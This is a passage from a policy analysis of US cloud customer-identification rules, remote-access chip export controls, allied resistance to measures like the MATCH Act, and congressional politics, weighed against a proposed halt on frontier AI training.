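*Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, set out the most detailed version of wider customer identification. It carried out two presidential orders. Trump signed the first on January 19, 2021, because foreign hackers were renting American servers and moving to new ones before investigators could trace them. Biden's AI order of October 2023 added reporting on large training runs.

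The proposal applied to American companies that rent out computing power, storage or networks, and to American resellers of those services, but not to their foreign subsidiaries. Each company would collect every customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and IP addresses, but would only have to verify the identity of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners. A beneficial owner is someone who controls the customer or owns at least 25 percent of it. An American customer's details would need checking only if a foreign owner joined the account or someone resold part of it abroad. Foreign resellers would need a similar identification program, and a provider that learned a reseller had none would have to stop doing business with it within 30 days.

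A provider would also have to tell Commerce when a deal could let a foreign customer train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The report would give the customer's details and disclose the training run. Commerce did not say how large a model had to be and planned to set the technical conditions later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* warned that the definition could cover every sufficiently large model, whatever its purpose. Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order* pointed out that the provider would have to work out whether a customer might be training a model covered by the rule.

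Commerce could exempt a provider from the identification program if its security practices were good enough, and could also exempt particular resellers or types of account.

Commerce does not appear to have finalized any of this. Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office, which removed the instruction to require training-run reports. He issued the 2021 order himself, so his administration would find it easier to revive the identity checks than the reports.

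### The November 2026 rule and the Remote Access Security Act

BIS advised companies in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the cloud was not subject to export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore use chips in Malaysia that no one could legally ship to it in China. The November rule narrows that gap by requiring a license for chips bound for data centers that serve Chinese companies on a large scale.

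A cloud company must find out where its large customers' parent companies are before it can tell its suppliers whether they need a license, even though this is not formally a customer identification rule. Morrison Foerster explain that the control also covers some changes of use after the chips have arrived, so one check at the time of purchase is not enough. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. A provider that relied on this exemption would need some idea of what its Chinese customer was running. The separate exemption for American buyers in Malaysia and the four other newly listed countries depends on monthly reports.

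The rule concerns data centers abroad. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026 but which has not become law, would also cover foreign customers of data centers in the United States. It would give BIS the authority to regulate their access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes, but BIS would still have to write the detailed rules. Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, expects cloud companies to need stronger customer verification and records of individual transactions.

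### What companies have objected to

The 2024 proposal summarizes 21 comments that Commerce received on a 2021 notice. The commenters generally supported checking the identity of all prospective customers, though some thought it would be useless because skilled hackers would get around it. Most expected the costs to be substantial. Providers usually asked new customers for an email address and a means of payment, but the other information they collected varied.

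Some commenters worried about conflicts with European and Californian privacy law. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. That warning was about a separate power in the 2021 order, which lets Commerce restrict accounts for named foreigners or entire countries. Customers may tolerate identification checks but will avoid a provider that might have to cut them off with little notice. A halt would give American customers the same worry about being cut off.

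Commerce estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The lower figure counts the main providers, and the higher one adds every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which probably don't resell cloud services. About 99 percent of those resellers had 500 or fewer employees. If the true number was near the top of the range, most affected firms would be small, with little money for compliance.

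Commerce then made concessions to the companies. It let providers design their own checks, dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers, and offered the exemption for good security practices that many commenters had requested. This looks like an ordinary negotiation over cost. But the comments came two years before anyone proposed reports on training runs, so they are weak evidence of how cloud companies would react to a halt.

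Objections to the newer measures are more about scope. *AI Export Controls*, from the center-right American Action Forum, argued that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would probably hold back AI development in the United States as well as abroad. Companies have until January 19, 2027 to comment on the November rule. Morrison Foerster advised them to focus on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. That method may force some operators to separate the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest.

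The firm also called some of BIS's statements about the legal status of past remote-access deals "significant but contestable". Cloud companies had relied on BIS's advice for 17 years. If BIS now treats some of those deals as illegal, the companies will be slower to believe a promise to use new customer data for only one purpose.

### One customer, 20,000 chips

Suppose a firm rents 20,000 H100-class chips for three months. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the contract is worth about $86 million. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates 790 million units of total processing performance with roughly 50,000 high-end chips, so this firm would be renting about 316 million units, 26 times the November threshold.

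The table compares what the provider would have to know about this customer for each purpose.

| | To keep out a Chinese military user | To enforce a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Legal identity | Yes, to check against lists of barred parties | Yes, for American firms too |
| Parent company and owners | Yes, this matters most | Only to connect accounts with the same owner |
| Users behind a reseller | Yes, if they may be barred or tied to a military | Yes, if they may be training a large model |
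| Location of the chips | Yes, because license rules vary by country | Yes, to know who can order a stop |
| Number of chips | Yes, to compare with the threshold | Yes, with the hours of use |
| Type of workload | Rarely | Yes, to tell training from other work |
| Running total of calculations | No | Yes, for each model |
| Use of other providers | Only to find links to a barred user | Yes, to complete the total |

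For the security purpose, the hard part is finding out who owns the customer. A Chinese military institute that wanted to rent 20,000 chips would use a front company, perhaps in Singapore, with clean paperwork and a plausible business. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the user screening BIS required in January 2026 for chip sales to China has to cover ties to foreign militaries. Under the Federal Register (2026) text, the applicant has to list remote users with a Chinese parent company, even if the users are elsewhere. A provider that knows a customer is a front can refuse it without knowing what it wanted to compute.

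Ownership matters much less for a halt. Even if the customer were a well-known California company with nothing to hide, the provider would still have to find out whether it was training a model and how far the training had gone.

A rough calculation shows why the total is hard to use. An H100 can do about 10^15 calculations a second, and a training run might achieve 40 percent of that. At that rate, the firm would pass 10^25 calculations, the starting ceiling that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggested, after about two weeks. It would finish its three months at about 6 × 10^25, below the stopgap threshold of 10^26 in Biden's 2023 order. The provider would have to stop this customer in its third week under the lower ceiling but not under the higher one. Frontier developers now use far more computing power than this, so a halt aimed only at them might set a higher limit, but the provider would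 still have to track the total.

Billing records would help, since they show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but they give only an upper limit on the number of calculations. The same 20,000 chips running at full speed for three months could do about 1.6 × 10^26 calculations, so the records alone would not show whether the firm had passed 10^26. They also would not distinguish a training run from three months of answering chatbot queries.

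The firm could also divide the work among ten providers, with 2,000 chips at each. Ignoring the efficiency lost by distributing the training, each provider would count about 6 × 10^24 calculations, which is below even the lower ceiling. Someone would have to combine all ten records and show that they belonged to one model. A Chinese company that divided its rental the same way would still exceed the November threshold at every provider that kept its 2,000 chips in one data center. It would need at least 27 unlinked data centers to stay under the threshold everywhere.

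Security rules have sometimes covered workloads too. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a program for approved foreign data centers, which had to report twice a year on their chip inventory and current computing, according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). In its *AI Diffusion Rule*, BIS warned cloud companies about helping to train certain advanced models for customers headquartered outside a list of favored countries. It has since abolished the category of controlled models behind that warning. Neither measure required a running total on American customers.

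### Whether the burden or the purpose would matter more

Cloud companies are unlikely to object strongly to the paperwork of identifying large customers. A provider already knows something about any customer that signs an $86 million contract, so verifying a name and a parent company would add little to the cost of the deal. Identity checks are expensive when they apply to huge numbers of small accounts, most of which could never train a frontier model. A rule for a halt could exempt those accounts, which would make its identity checks cheaper than the 2024 proposal's, but it would need some way to catch customers who split their work among small accounts.

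Inspecting workloads is a more serious burden. AI developers treat their training methods as trade secrets, and several of the biggest cloud companies develop competing models. OpenAI or Anthropic might not want Google or Microsoft to examine its training runs on the government's behalf. Providers could report only chip-hours and a customer's signed description of the work, which would expose less but be easier to falsify.

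At least among large providers, the halt purpose would probably still provoke more opposition than the burden of identifying more customers. Under a security rule, they lose some Chinese customers and some foreign customers who dislike the checks. A halt could end training contracts with their largest American customers. Providers would already have paid for the chips, so they would lose money on any they could not rent out for something else. A cloud company that trains its own models would also be helping to build a system that could stop its own research. Commerce's use of export controls against Anthropic in June 2026 makes it harder to assure these companies that a power over foreign users will never affect American ones.

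Considering each cause alone helps separate their effects. If BIS asked for running totals on foreign customers to catch Chinese military projects, cloud companies would probably object to the cost and raise confidentiality concerns, much as they did in 2021, and try to narrow the rule. If Congress declared a halt purpose without requiring new data, the companies' costs would not change, but their lawyers would tell them to oppose it before data requirements followed. No one has tried either, so this is a judgment about incentives.

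A halt purpose would also weaken the legal case for the checks. The 2024 proposal rested on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which deals with threats that come wholly or substantially from abroad. The act suits a rule about foreign hackers, but it would be a poor basis for collecting the computing totals of a Californian company that sells to Americans. The government would probably need a new law, and cloud companies would have more chances to block it.

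### Why large providers might accept a rule anyway

Large providers have some reasons to accept wider identification. They can spread the cost of a compliance department over many more customers than a small reseller can, and they want their competitors to follow the same rules. According to an article on the legal news site JD Supra, the 2024 proposal did not directly bind foreign providers, though it would set a "baseline regulatory playing field" for the industry. The fear of losing customers was therefore reasonable, because a foreign rival could have advertised that it asked fewer questions.

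The November rule deals with this better because it applies to the chips, which a data center in Malaysia needs whether its owner is Malaysian or American. The American owner can avoid the license by accepting monthly reporting, and large American cloud companies may find that worthwhile. Microsoft's support for the GAIN AI Act had already shown that a cloud company will back a chip control that gives it an advantage.

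This argument is much stronger for identity checks than for a halt. If every provider has to verify its customers, none loses business to a less careful rival, and total demand for computing hardly changes. A halt on frontier training may reduce revenue for all of them, though a large provider would still prefer a halt that bound everyone to one that bound only its own customers.

Equal treatment would also be harder to arrange. A rule on cloud rentals would apply to a developer that rents computers, through its provider, but not to Google when it trains a model in its own data centers. To treat them equally, the government would need reports from developers as well as cloud companies. It would also need limits on American customers who moved their training abroad, and the host countries' governments would have to help enforce them.

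## Why allied governments want a narrow security justification

How well the existing controls work already depends on some allied governments. Companies in the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea make chips, memory and chipmaking machines that American companies can't easily replace. Washington can force some of these companies to follow its rules, but it relies on their governments for much of the enforcement. The Dutch and Japanese governments adopted their own chip controls in 2023, justifying them on security grounds and taking care not to name China.

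### What each ally supplies

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of its advanced ones. Each chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly and is made mostly by two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung. TSMC prints its finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML of the Netherlands builds. ASML also dominates the more advanced kinds of deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older method that can still produce fairly advanced chips. Japan's Tokyo Electron supplies nearly all the machines that coat silicon wafers with light-sensitive chemicals before EUV exposure.

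Chung estimates in *A Playbook for Winning the AI Race* that the United States has roughly ten times China's stock of advanced AI chips. Chung argues that the United States and these four partners together control virtually every critical step in making more. The United States alone controls far fewer of those steps.

The allies depend on the United States too. ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego, so Washington could cut off a part the company cannot do without. Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory factories in China and need American permission to keep equipping them.

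Like the American toolmakers, these countries have less to fear from limits on training runs than from the production caps that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. Those caps would require far more of them than the present controls do.

| | Main contribution | What controls on China ask | What a production cap would ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | Refuse some Chinese orders | Limit orders from Taiwan, South Korea and the United States too |
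| Japan | Coating, cleaning and other tools | Refuse some Chinese orders | Limit orders from the same friendly customers |
| Taiwan | Fabrication of AI chips | Refuse to make advanced chips for Chinese AI firms | Make fewer chips for American designers |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | Keep the best memory from China | Sell less memory to Nvidia and its rivals |

ASML expects about 20 percent of its 2026 sales to come from China (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). A production cap that cut its orders from other countries by a quarter would therefore reduce its revenue by as much as losing all its sales to China.

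Allied governments have considered drastic measures when the threat was specific. Bloomberg reported in May 2024 that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could remotely disable its machines in Taiwan if China invaded. A Dutch government could accept disabling the machines in that emergency and still refuse to disable those in TSMC's factories in peacetime.

### How far Washington can act alone

BIS has two main ways to control goods made abroad. The foreign direct product rule covers items made with certain American technology. A second rule normally covers a foreign product going to China if controlled American parts make up more than 25 percent of its value.

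In October 2023 BIS lowered that share to zero for some of ASML's DUV machines if they were going to advanced Chinese factories and the exporting country did not control them itself. ASML then needed American permission to ship those machines from the Netherlands. In September 2024 the Dutch government put the two models concerned under its own licensing, so that ASML could apply in The Hague instead. The Dutch regained the licensing decision by adopting a policy similar to Washington's, which gave Washington an allied control on the machines.

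BIS claimed wider authority over foreign chipmaking equipment in December 2024, but exempted a list of countries that included the Netherlands and Japan and not South Korea or Taiwan. The exemption gave allies a reason to keep their own controls, and it let Washington avoid a dispute with the two governments whose toolmakers mattered most.

The MATCH Act would take away much of that choice. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that allies would have 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply American controls to their equipment.

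Such a law could probably change what ASML ships, because the company cannot easily give up its American suppliers and customers. But the United States would find it harder to make a reluctant government help. American officials need Dutch permission to inspect a warehouse in the Netherlands, and Dutch prosecutors have no duty to enforce an American rule. Chung adds that China can get around controls by using other suppliers if allies don't coordinate with the United States.

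Hoefer (2025), a Washington lobbyist, warned in *AI Export Controls Need A Touch-Up, Not An Overhaul* that allies may start building AI supply chains that Washington cannot influence if they come to see American policy as protectionist or unpredictable. Nobody could build a replacement for Nvidia or ASML quickly, but a halt might have to last for years, which would give dissatisfied allies time to try.

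### The reasons the Dutch and Japanese governments gave

Liesje Schreinemacher, then the Dutch trade minister, told parliament in a letter of March 8, 2023 that the Netherlands would control some advanced DUV machines for reasons of national and international security. The letter named neither China nor ASML. The rule that followed in September required a license for exports anywhere outside the European Union, and officials decided on applications case by case.

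On March 31, 2023, Japan announced its own controls on 23 types of chipmaking equipment. They took effect that July and required exporters to get individual licenses to ship the equipment anywhere except 42 friendly countries and territories. The trade minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, said that Japan did not have a particular country in mind and was meeting its responsibility for international peace as a technologically advanced nation.

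Officials can apply a country-neutral rule unevenly, by approving machines for Taiwan and refusing them to China. The neutral wording still lets a minister deny that the country has joined an American campaign against China. The wording did not persuade Beijing, which announced license requirements for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, three days after the Dutch published their rule.

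The law limits the reasons these governments can give for export controls. The EU sets trade policy for its members, and its 2021 dual-use regulation lets a member state control unlisted goods only for reasons of public security or human rights. A Dutch rule meant mainly to keep American companies ahead of Chinese ones would be difficult to defend in court. Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act lets the government require licenses for exports that could endanger international peace and security.

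A halt purpose might fit these laws better than an economic one. In 1995 the European Court of Justice read "public security" broadly, accepting that it could include the risk of a serious disturbance to foreign relations. A Dutch minister could argue that an AI system beyond human control would threaten the public at least as much as a Chinese missile. But to support a production cap, the minister would have to explain why selling a lithography machine to TSMC endangers Dutch public security, and no court has considered such a claim. Japan's law also lets the government restrict exports to carry out a treaty, so Japan could join a halt agreed by treaty more easily than one the United States had declared alone.

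### ASML's complaint about economic motives

In September 2024 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told an investor conference that the American campaign to restrict the company's exports had become more "economically motivated". He thought it was getting harder to present the campaign as a matter of national security. His predecessor, Peter Wennink, had complained in July that ideology rather than facts was driving the debate.

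Fouquet was defending a large market. China had accounted for about half of ASML's machine sales by value in the first half of 2024, partly because Chinese chipmakers were stocking up before new restrictions. A company in that position would probably question the American motive whatever it was.

Two days after Fouquet's complaint, the Dutch government announced license requirements for the two DUV models anyway, and the trade minister, Reinette Klever, gave security as the reason. The Dutch lost little by agreeing, since BIS already controlled those machines. But they did not agree to the limits American officials had been requesting since the spring of 2024 on servicing machines already in China. Two years later, members of Congress proposed to impose those limits through the MATCH Act.

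The suspicion of a second motive did not end Dutch consent to the controls, though it may have limited how far the Dutch would go. Nobody can separate its effect from that of ASML's commercial interest, because both give the government reason to resist. But the suspicion clearly gave opponents a respectable argument. Dutch ministers had told parliament that the controls were for security, and if the real aim was to help American chipmakers, they would have misled parliament.

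The US government has since made the complaint more believable. Chung writes that the Trump administration suspended a rule on affiliates of blacklisted Chinese companies for a year in return for China pausing its controls on rare earths. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) recounts that the administration also relaxed controls on Nvidia's H200 while putting a 25 percent tariff on the chips. Dutch voters might well ask why ASML should give up Chinese customers for security while the US government takes a share of Nvidia's sales to them.

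Chung advises Washington to concentrate on the threat it shares with its allies. Otherwise, they may fear that it will use sensitive information they provide for other political ends, such as a trade deal. A halt purpose would raise the same worry. A European intelligence agency that reports Chinese front companies to BIS might be more cautious if BIS could use the same channel to restrict European AI developers.

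### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the first American chip control to ration most of the world. BIS sorted countries into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close allies and partners, including Britain, Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, could buy chips almost freely.
- Some 120 countries each had a national cap of roughly 50,000 high-end chips from 2025 to 2027, with exceptions for small orders and approved data center companies. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington.
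- China, Russia and other countries under arms embargo could get almost none.

Only ten of the EU's 27 members were in the top tier. Poland, Portugal, Greece and 14 others faced caps, although most of them belonged to NATO. The split was hard to reconcile with the EU's single market, where a company can normally ship a server from Germany to Poland as easily as from Berlin to Munich.

On the day BIS released the rule, European Commission members Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič protested in a joint statement that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk, and that selling it chips without limits was in the American interest. Poland objected to its place in the middle tier.

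The rule was presented as a security measure, but to a Polish minister it looked like a ranking of friends. BIS largely accepted this criticism when it announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule. It objected first that the rule would stifle American innovation, but it also blamed the rule for damaging relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS was by then under a new administration, which had reasons to exaggerate its predecessor's mistakes.

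The quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose would apply to every country, so Poland could no longer complain that Germany got better treatment. It could still object to the shortage itself, and it might doubt that an American-led scheme would hold American companies to the same limits, since the Diffusion Rule did not cap chip purchases inside the United States.

### The fight over the MATCH Act

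The Dutch government has fought the MATCH Act since senators of both parties introduced it in April 2026, even though its security purpose is about as narrow as a chip bill's could be. The bill aims only at China's supply of chipmaking tools.

Dutch ministers first tried to change the bill through quiet talks. The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, met American officials in Washington in late June. *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (NL Times, 2026) describes the trip as the cabinet's second visit there over the bill in a short time. The same month, the Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates chip and AI supply chains to reduce reliance on China. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. According to *Trade minister Sjoerdsma to fly to US to lobby against Match Act* (Darroch, 2026), the Dutch hoped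 membership would persuade Congress that it didn't need more restrictions on ASML.

That hope faded in the autumn. Reiners (2026) writes in *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* that the bill looked unlikely to pass until the scandal over Jensen Huang and Megaspeed broke. Its supporters then set out to attach it to the annual defense bill.

The Dutch response became much sharper. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson called extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners", Stanciuc reports. Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" and that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all, according to Quell. If the bill becomes law, the Dutch government plans to ask Washington not to enforce it and to consider countermeasures with the EU. Ma (2026) relays that plan from Reuters in *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML*,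 published in the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper.

Parliament then wrote to Congress, arguing that the bill could undermine the technological advantage Washington wants to protect, according to The Hague Insider's *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act* (2026). On December 4, Prime Minister Rob Jetten announced a letter from the cabinet as well. Nieuws.nl's *Kabinet waarschuwt VS voor beperkingen ASML* (2026) reports that he called the bill unwise, and unnecessary given existing rules and agreements. He added that Europeans must be able to decide their own economic future.

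Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on November 30. Germany has a stake because Zeiss and Trumpf are key suppliers to ASML. EU trade commissioner Šefčovič said afterward that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and offered closer coordination on an equal footing. These details come from Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). Xinhua is China's state news agency and has reason to emphasize a quarrel between Washington and its allies, but it was relaying a POLITICO report, and Dutch and European outlets describe the dispute similarly.

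Šefčovič also claimed that European export controls were effective and had "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). That is doubtful if he meant that no European tool helps China make advanced AI chips. Chung explains that current rules allow some older DUV machines into China for less advanced production, and that some industry experts believe Chinese factories can use them to make Huawei's AI chips. The bill's sponsors therefore have a real security argument, whatever other motives Europeans suspect.

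The Europeans mostly objected to Washington deciding for them, the cost to ASML and its suppliers, and the risk of helping Chinese competitors, rather than to the bill's purpose. The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026) that the EU told Washington it shared the American goal on common security but warned it against coercion. A narrow security justification may be necessary for European consent, but it is not enough when Washington presents the measure as an ultimatum.

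Europeans also share only part of the American aim. They have agreed to keep some tools from the Chinese military, but Reiners argues that European governments have no interest in undermining China's AI sector as a whole, and that the EU benefits when Chinese developers compete with closed American models. Most of the Chinese models have downloadable weights, so European companies can run them on their own computers. If Washington added a halt purpose to a demand like the MATCH Act, Europeans would have to decide whether they wanted AI development to slow at all, and could no longer reply that they shared the goal and disputed only the method.

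The MATCH Act might still pass and work. ASML can absorb the loss of Chinese sales, with third-quarter sales of €11.7 billion and a net profit of €5 billion. China's share of its revenue has fallen from nearly a third in 2025. The White House would have discretion over enforcement, which Reiners expects could soften the toughest provisions. But if the Netherlands restricted sales to China only under threat, Washington could hardly count on its goodwill for a scheme that restricted sales to everyone.

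### Whether a universal aim would be easier to defend

Some allied leaders might find it easier to defend a universal safety aim than controls directed at China, because China can punish countries that join such controls. Reiners notes that European companies also suffered when Beijing restricted rare earth exports in 2025 in response to American trade actions. That October, China blocked exports from the Chinese factory of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, after the Dutch government had taken control of the company. European carmakers warned of shortages. A rule that applied equally to American, Chinese and European developers would give Beijing less reason to single out the Dutch.

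Such a rule would also be country-neutral, like the Dutch and Japanese controls. Both governments already require licenses for exports to many destinations, so they could add a safety reason without naming a new target.

Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, is the most prominent allied leader to propose a universal aim. On November 30, 2026, the day of the EU trade ministers' meeting, he told a parliamentary committee that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of the largest economies to seek what he calls a Manchester Compact, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026).

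Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* that Burnham has presented Britain as an honest broker since September. The government's own AI Security Institute has given him grounds for concern, saying that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody has reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

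The support does not yet extend to chips. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) describes a proposed compact that would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks. None of these requires a license for hardware, so a government could agree to all three and keep buying as many Nvidia chips as it can afford. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham has also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law, so Britain does not plan to bind its own developers first.

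The G20 is also a poor place to negotiate export controls. It works by consensus, and China is a member. Beijing could sign a statement about human control, but an agreement to restrict Chinese access to chips would be almost impossible. The Netherlands and Taiwan, which control the most important steps in making AI chips, are not members. Britain has no lithography company like ASML and no factory that makes leading AI chips, so its support could not make up for losing Dutch consent to controls on chipmaking equipment.

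An earlier British initiative had the same limits. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of potentially catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models. The signatories included China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands. Several governments founded AI safety institutes around that time. No signatory used the declaration to justify licensing chip exports, and when the Dutch extended their lithography controls the next year, they cited security.

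Chatham House, a British research institute, recommends some of the tools a halt would need. It wants the United States and its partners to expand their export controls to include compute thresholds, limits on who can run advanced models and checks on cloud customers, and to enforce those controls jointly. But it presents these as ways to constrain adversaries and has not endorsed a universal aim. Burnham has endorsed such an aim, but without chip controls. Someone who wanted a halt purpose would have to persuade Chatham House to accept the universal aim and Burnham to accept the chip controls.

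The EU's AI Act is the best evidence that allies will accept binding limits for the sake of safety. The act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 calculations, the same figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest as a starting ceiling. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass that threshold. The Commission can demand safety measures and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

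These rules apply to American developers who sell in Europe, and they rest on European law that member states negotiated and approved. They control access to the European market but do not forbid anyone to train a model. The EU has also kept them separate from export licensing, so ASML can ship a machine to TSMC without anyone asking what the chips it makes will train. If the United States wanted European help with a halt, it would probably get further by asking the EU to extend this system than by adding a new purpose to American export law. Member states would still have to approve the extension, and the Dutch government would want to know how it would affect ASML.

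## How security-minded legislators and the White House would respond

The United States would have to adopt a halt purpose itself before it could ask an ally to accept one. The members of Congress who have done most to tighten chip controls mainly want them so that the United States builds more powerful AI before China does, and a halt purpose would conflict with that goal. Most of the lead sponsors are Republicans, and they have had to work without the support of a Republican White House. A halt purpose would give the White House another reason to oppose their bills, unrelated to Nvidia.

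### Legislators who want to win the race

Senator Jim Banks, who introduced the GAIN AI Act, also leads the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate. *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), his press release as republished by the local radio station WBIW, quotes him as saying that "we are in an AI race with the Chinese Communist Party" and that "the winner will determine the future of global military superiority." Anyone who believes this will see a halt as a way to lose the race. The AI OVERWATCH Act would order the Commerce Department to write an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy", so adding a halt purpose to the bill would require the department to plan both how to win the race and how to stop it.

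The other sponsors also assume that American development will continue. Brian Mast of Florida, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, leads the House version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, and Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska leads the MATCH Act. Neither bill would restrict American developers at home. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas, who leads the Chip Security Act in the Senate, argued when he introduced it in May 2025 that better tracking would let American companies sell more chips abroad without endangering national security.

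John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the House select committee on China, wants chip restrictions in the annual defense bill. After Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia, Moolenaar called for "strong safeguards when it comes to our technology and export controls" (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*).

Conservative campaign groups back the bills for similar reasons. In *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?* (West, 2026), a lobbyist for Heritage Action asks readers to imagine General Electric and Boeing selling Apollo parts to the Soviet Union. In that comparison, export controls protect an American program that is going as fast as it can.

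In August 2026, Heritage Action, American Compass and the Foundation for American Innovation urged House leaders to keep the three bills in the defense bill. In their letter, they called dominance in advanced AI chips "a national and economic security imperative", according to Chalfant's *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (2026). Support from such groups makes it easier for a Republican to vote against the chip industry and the White House. The groups would probably withdraw that support if a bill also aimed to restrain American developers.

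Security-minded legislators and the White House already want to slow AI in one country, China. US officials have tried for years to slow its progress by limiting its access to Nvidia's chips, as AsiaOne's *US lawmakers push China chip rules after Nvidia CEO allegations* (2026) explains. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* advises policymakers to expect the controls to slow China but not stop it. Legislators who support slowing China would object to a halt because it would slow the United States too.

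A halt that bound both countries would answer part of the objection, because it would leave the American lead roughly unchanged. But these legislators want tighter controls partly because they believe Chinese companies already get chips through smugglers and foreign data centers, so they would expect the same companies to cheat on a limit on training runs.

None of these legislators appears to have endorsed a pause. The China hawk who has come closest is Rep. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican who sits on Moolenaar's committee and introduced the AI Kill Switch Act with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Moran's support for the bill suggests that a China hawk can accept an emergency power to stop AI, at least when that power is separate from the chip controls.

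### The bills from 2025 to December 2026

The table shows how far each bill had got by early December 2026.

| Bill | Lead sponsors | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Banks (R), Warren (D) | Passed the Senate in the 2025 defense bill; negotiators then dropped it |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Mast (R), Banks (R) | Passed a House committee; in the proposed Senate amendment |
| Chip Security Act | Huizenga (R), Foster (D), Cotton (R) | Passed a House committee unanimously; in the proposed Senate amendment |
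| MATCH Act | Baumgartner (R), Ricketts (R) | Passed a House committee; in the proposed Senate amendment |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lawler (R) | Passed the House 369–22 in January 2026; awaiting the Senate |

In September 2025, supporters of the GAIN AI Act called it "a measured, technical, and time-sensitive solution", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025). The Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Advances Housing, National Security, and Supply Chain Wins in NDAA* reports that the Senate put the act in its version of the annual defense bill, which it passed in October by 77 votes to 20. House and Senate negotiators left the act out of the final text. The Senate passed that text in December, again by 77 to 20, and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins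 in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025).

The vote total on the defense bill was the same with the act and without it, so probably few senators cared enough about the act to change their vote on the whole bill. The small group of leaders who negotiated the final text decided whether to keep it. A halt purpose would have to get past a similar group, in private talks where one determined opponent can get a provision removed.

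Tim Scott of South Carolina has particular influence there because he chairs the Senate Banking Committee, which handles export controls. In December 2025 he supported a hard line on China but had not yet endorsed the main chip bills. The priorities his office celebrated in the final text included limits on American investment in China but no chip controls. Fox Business' *Scott pushes 'aggressive posture against China'* quotes him as wanting to "position America for the long run against China."

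Part of the GAIN AI Act survived the bill's defeat. Banks said in a press release that the administration adopted the bill's core principles in its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China, which requires exporters to show that the sales will not leave American buyers short. Banks has an interest in claiming credit, but the rule does overlap with the bill. The White House fought the bill but could still adopt its purpose of favoring American buyers. A halt purpose has no comparable appeal to an administration that wants American companies to build faster.

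In July 2026 the senators in charge of the defense bill included the next three bills in the manager's amendment, a package of changes they propose to add on the floor. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office reposted, treats this as a sign of broad support among senior senators.

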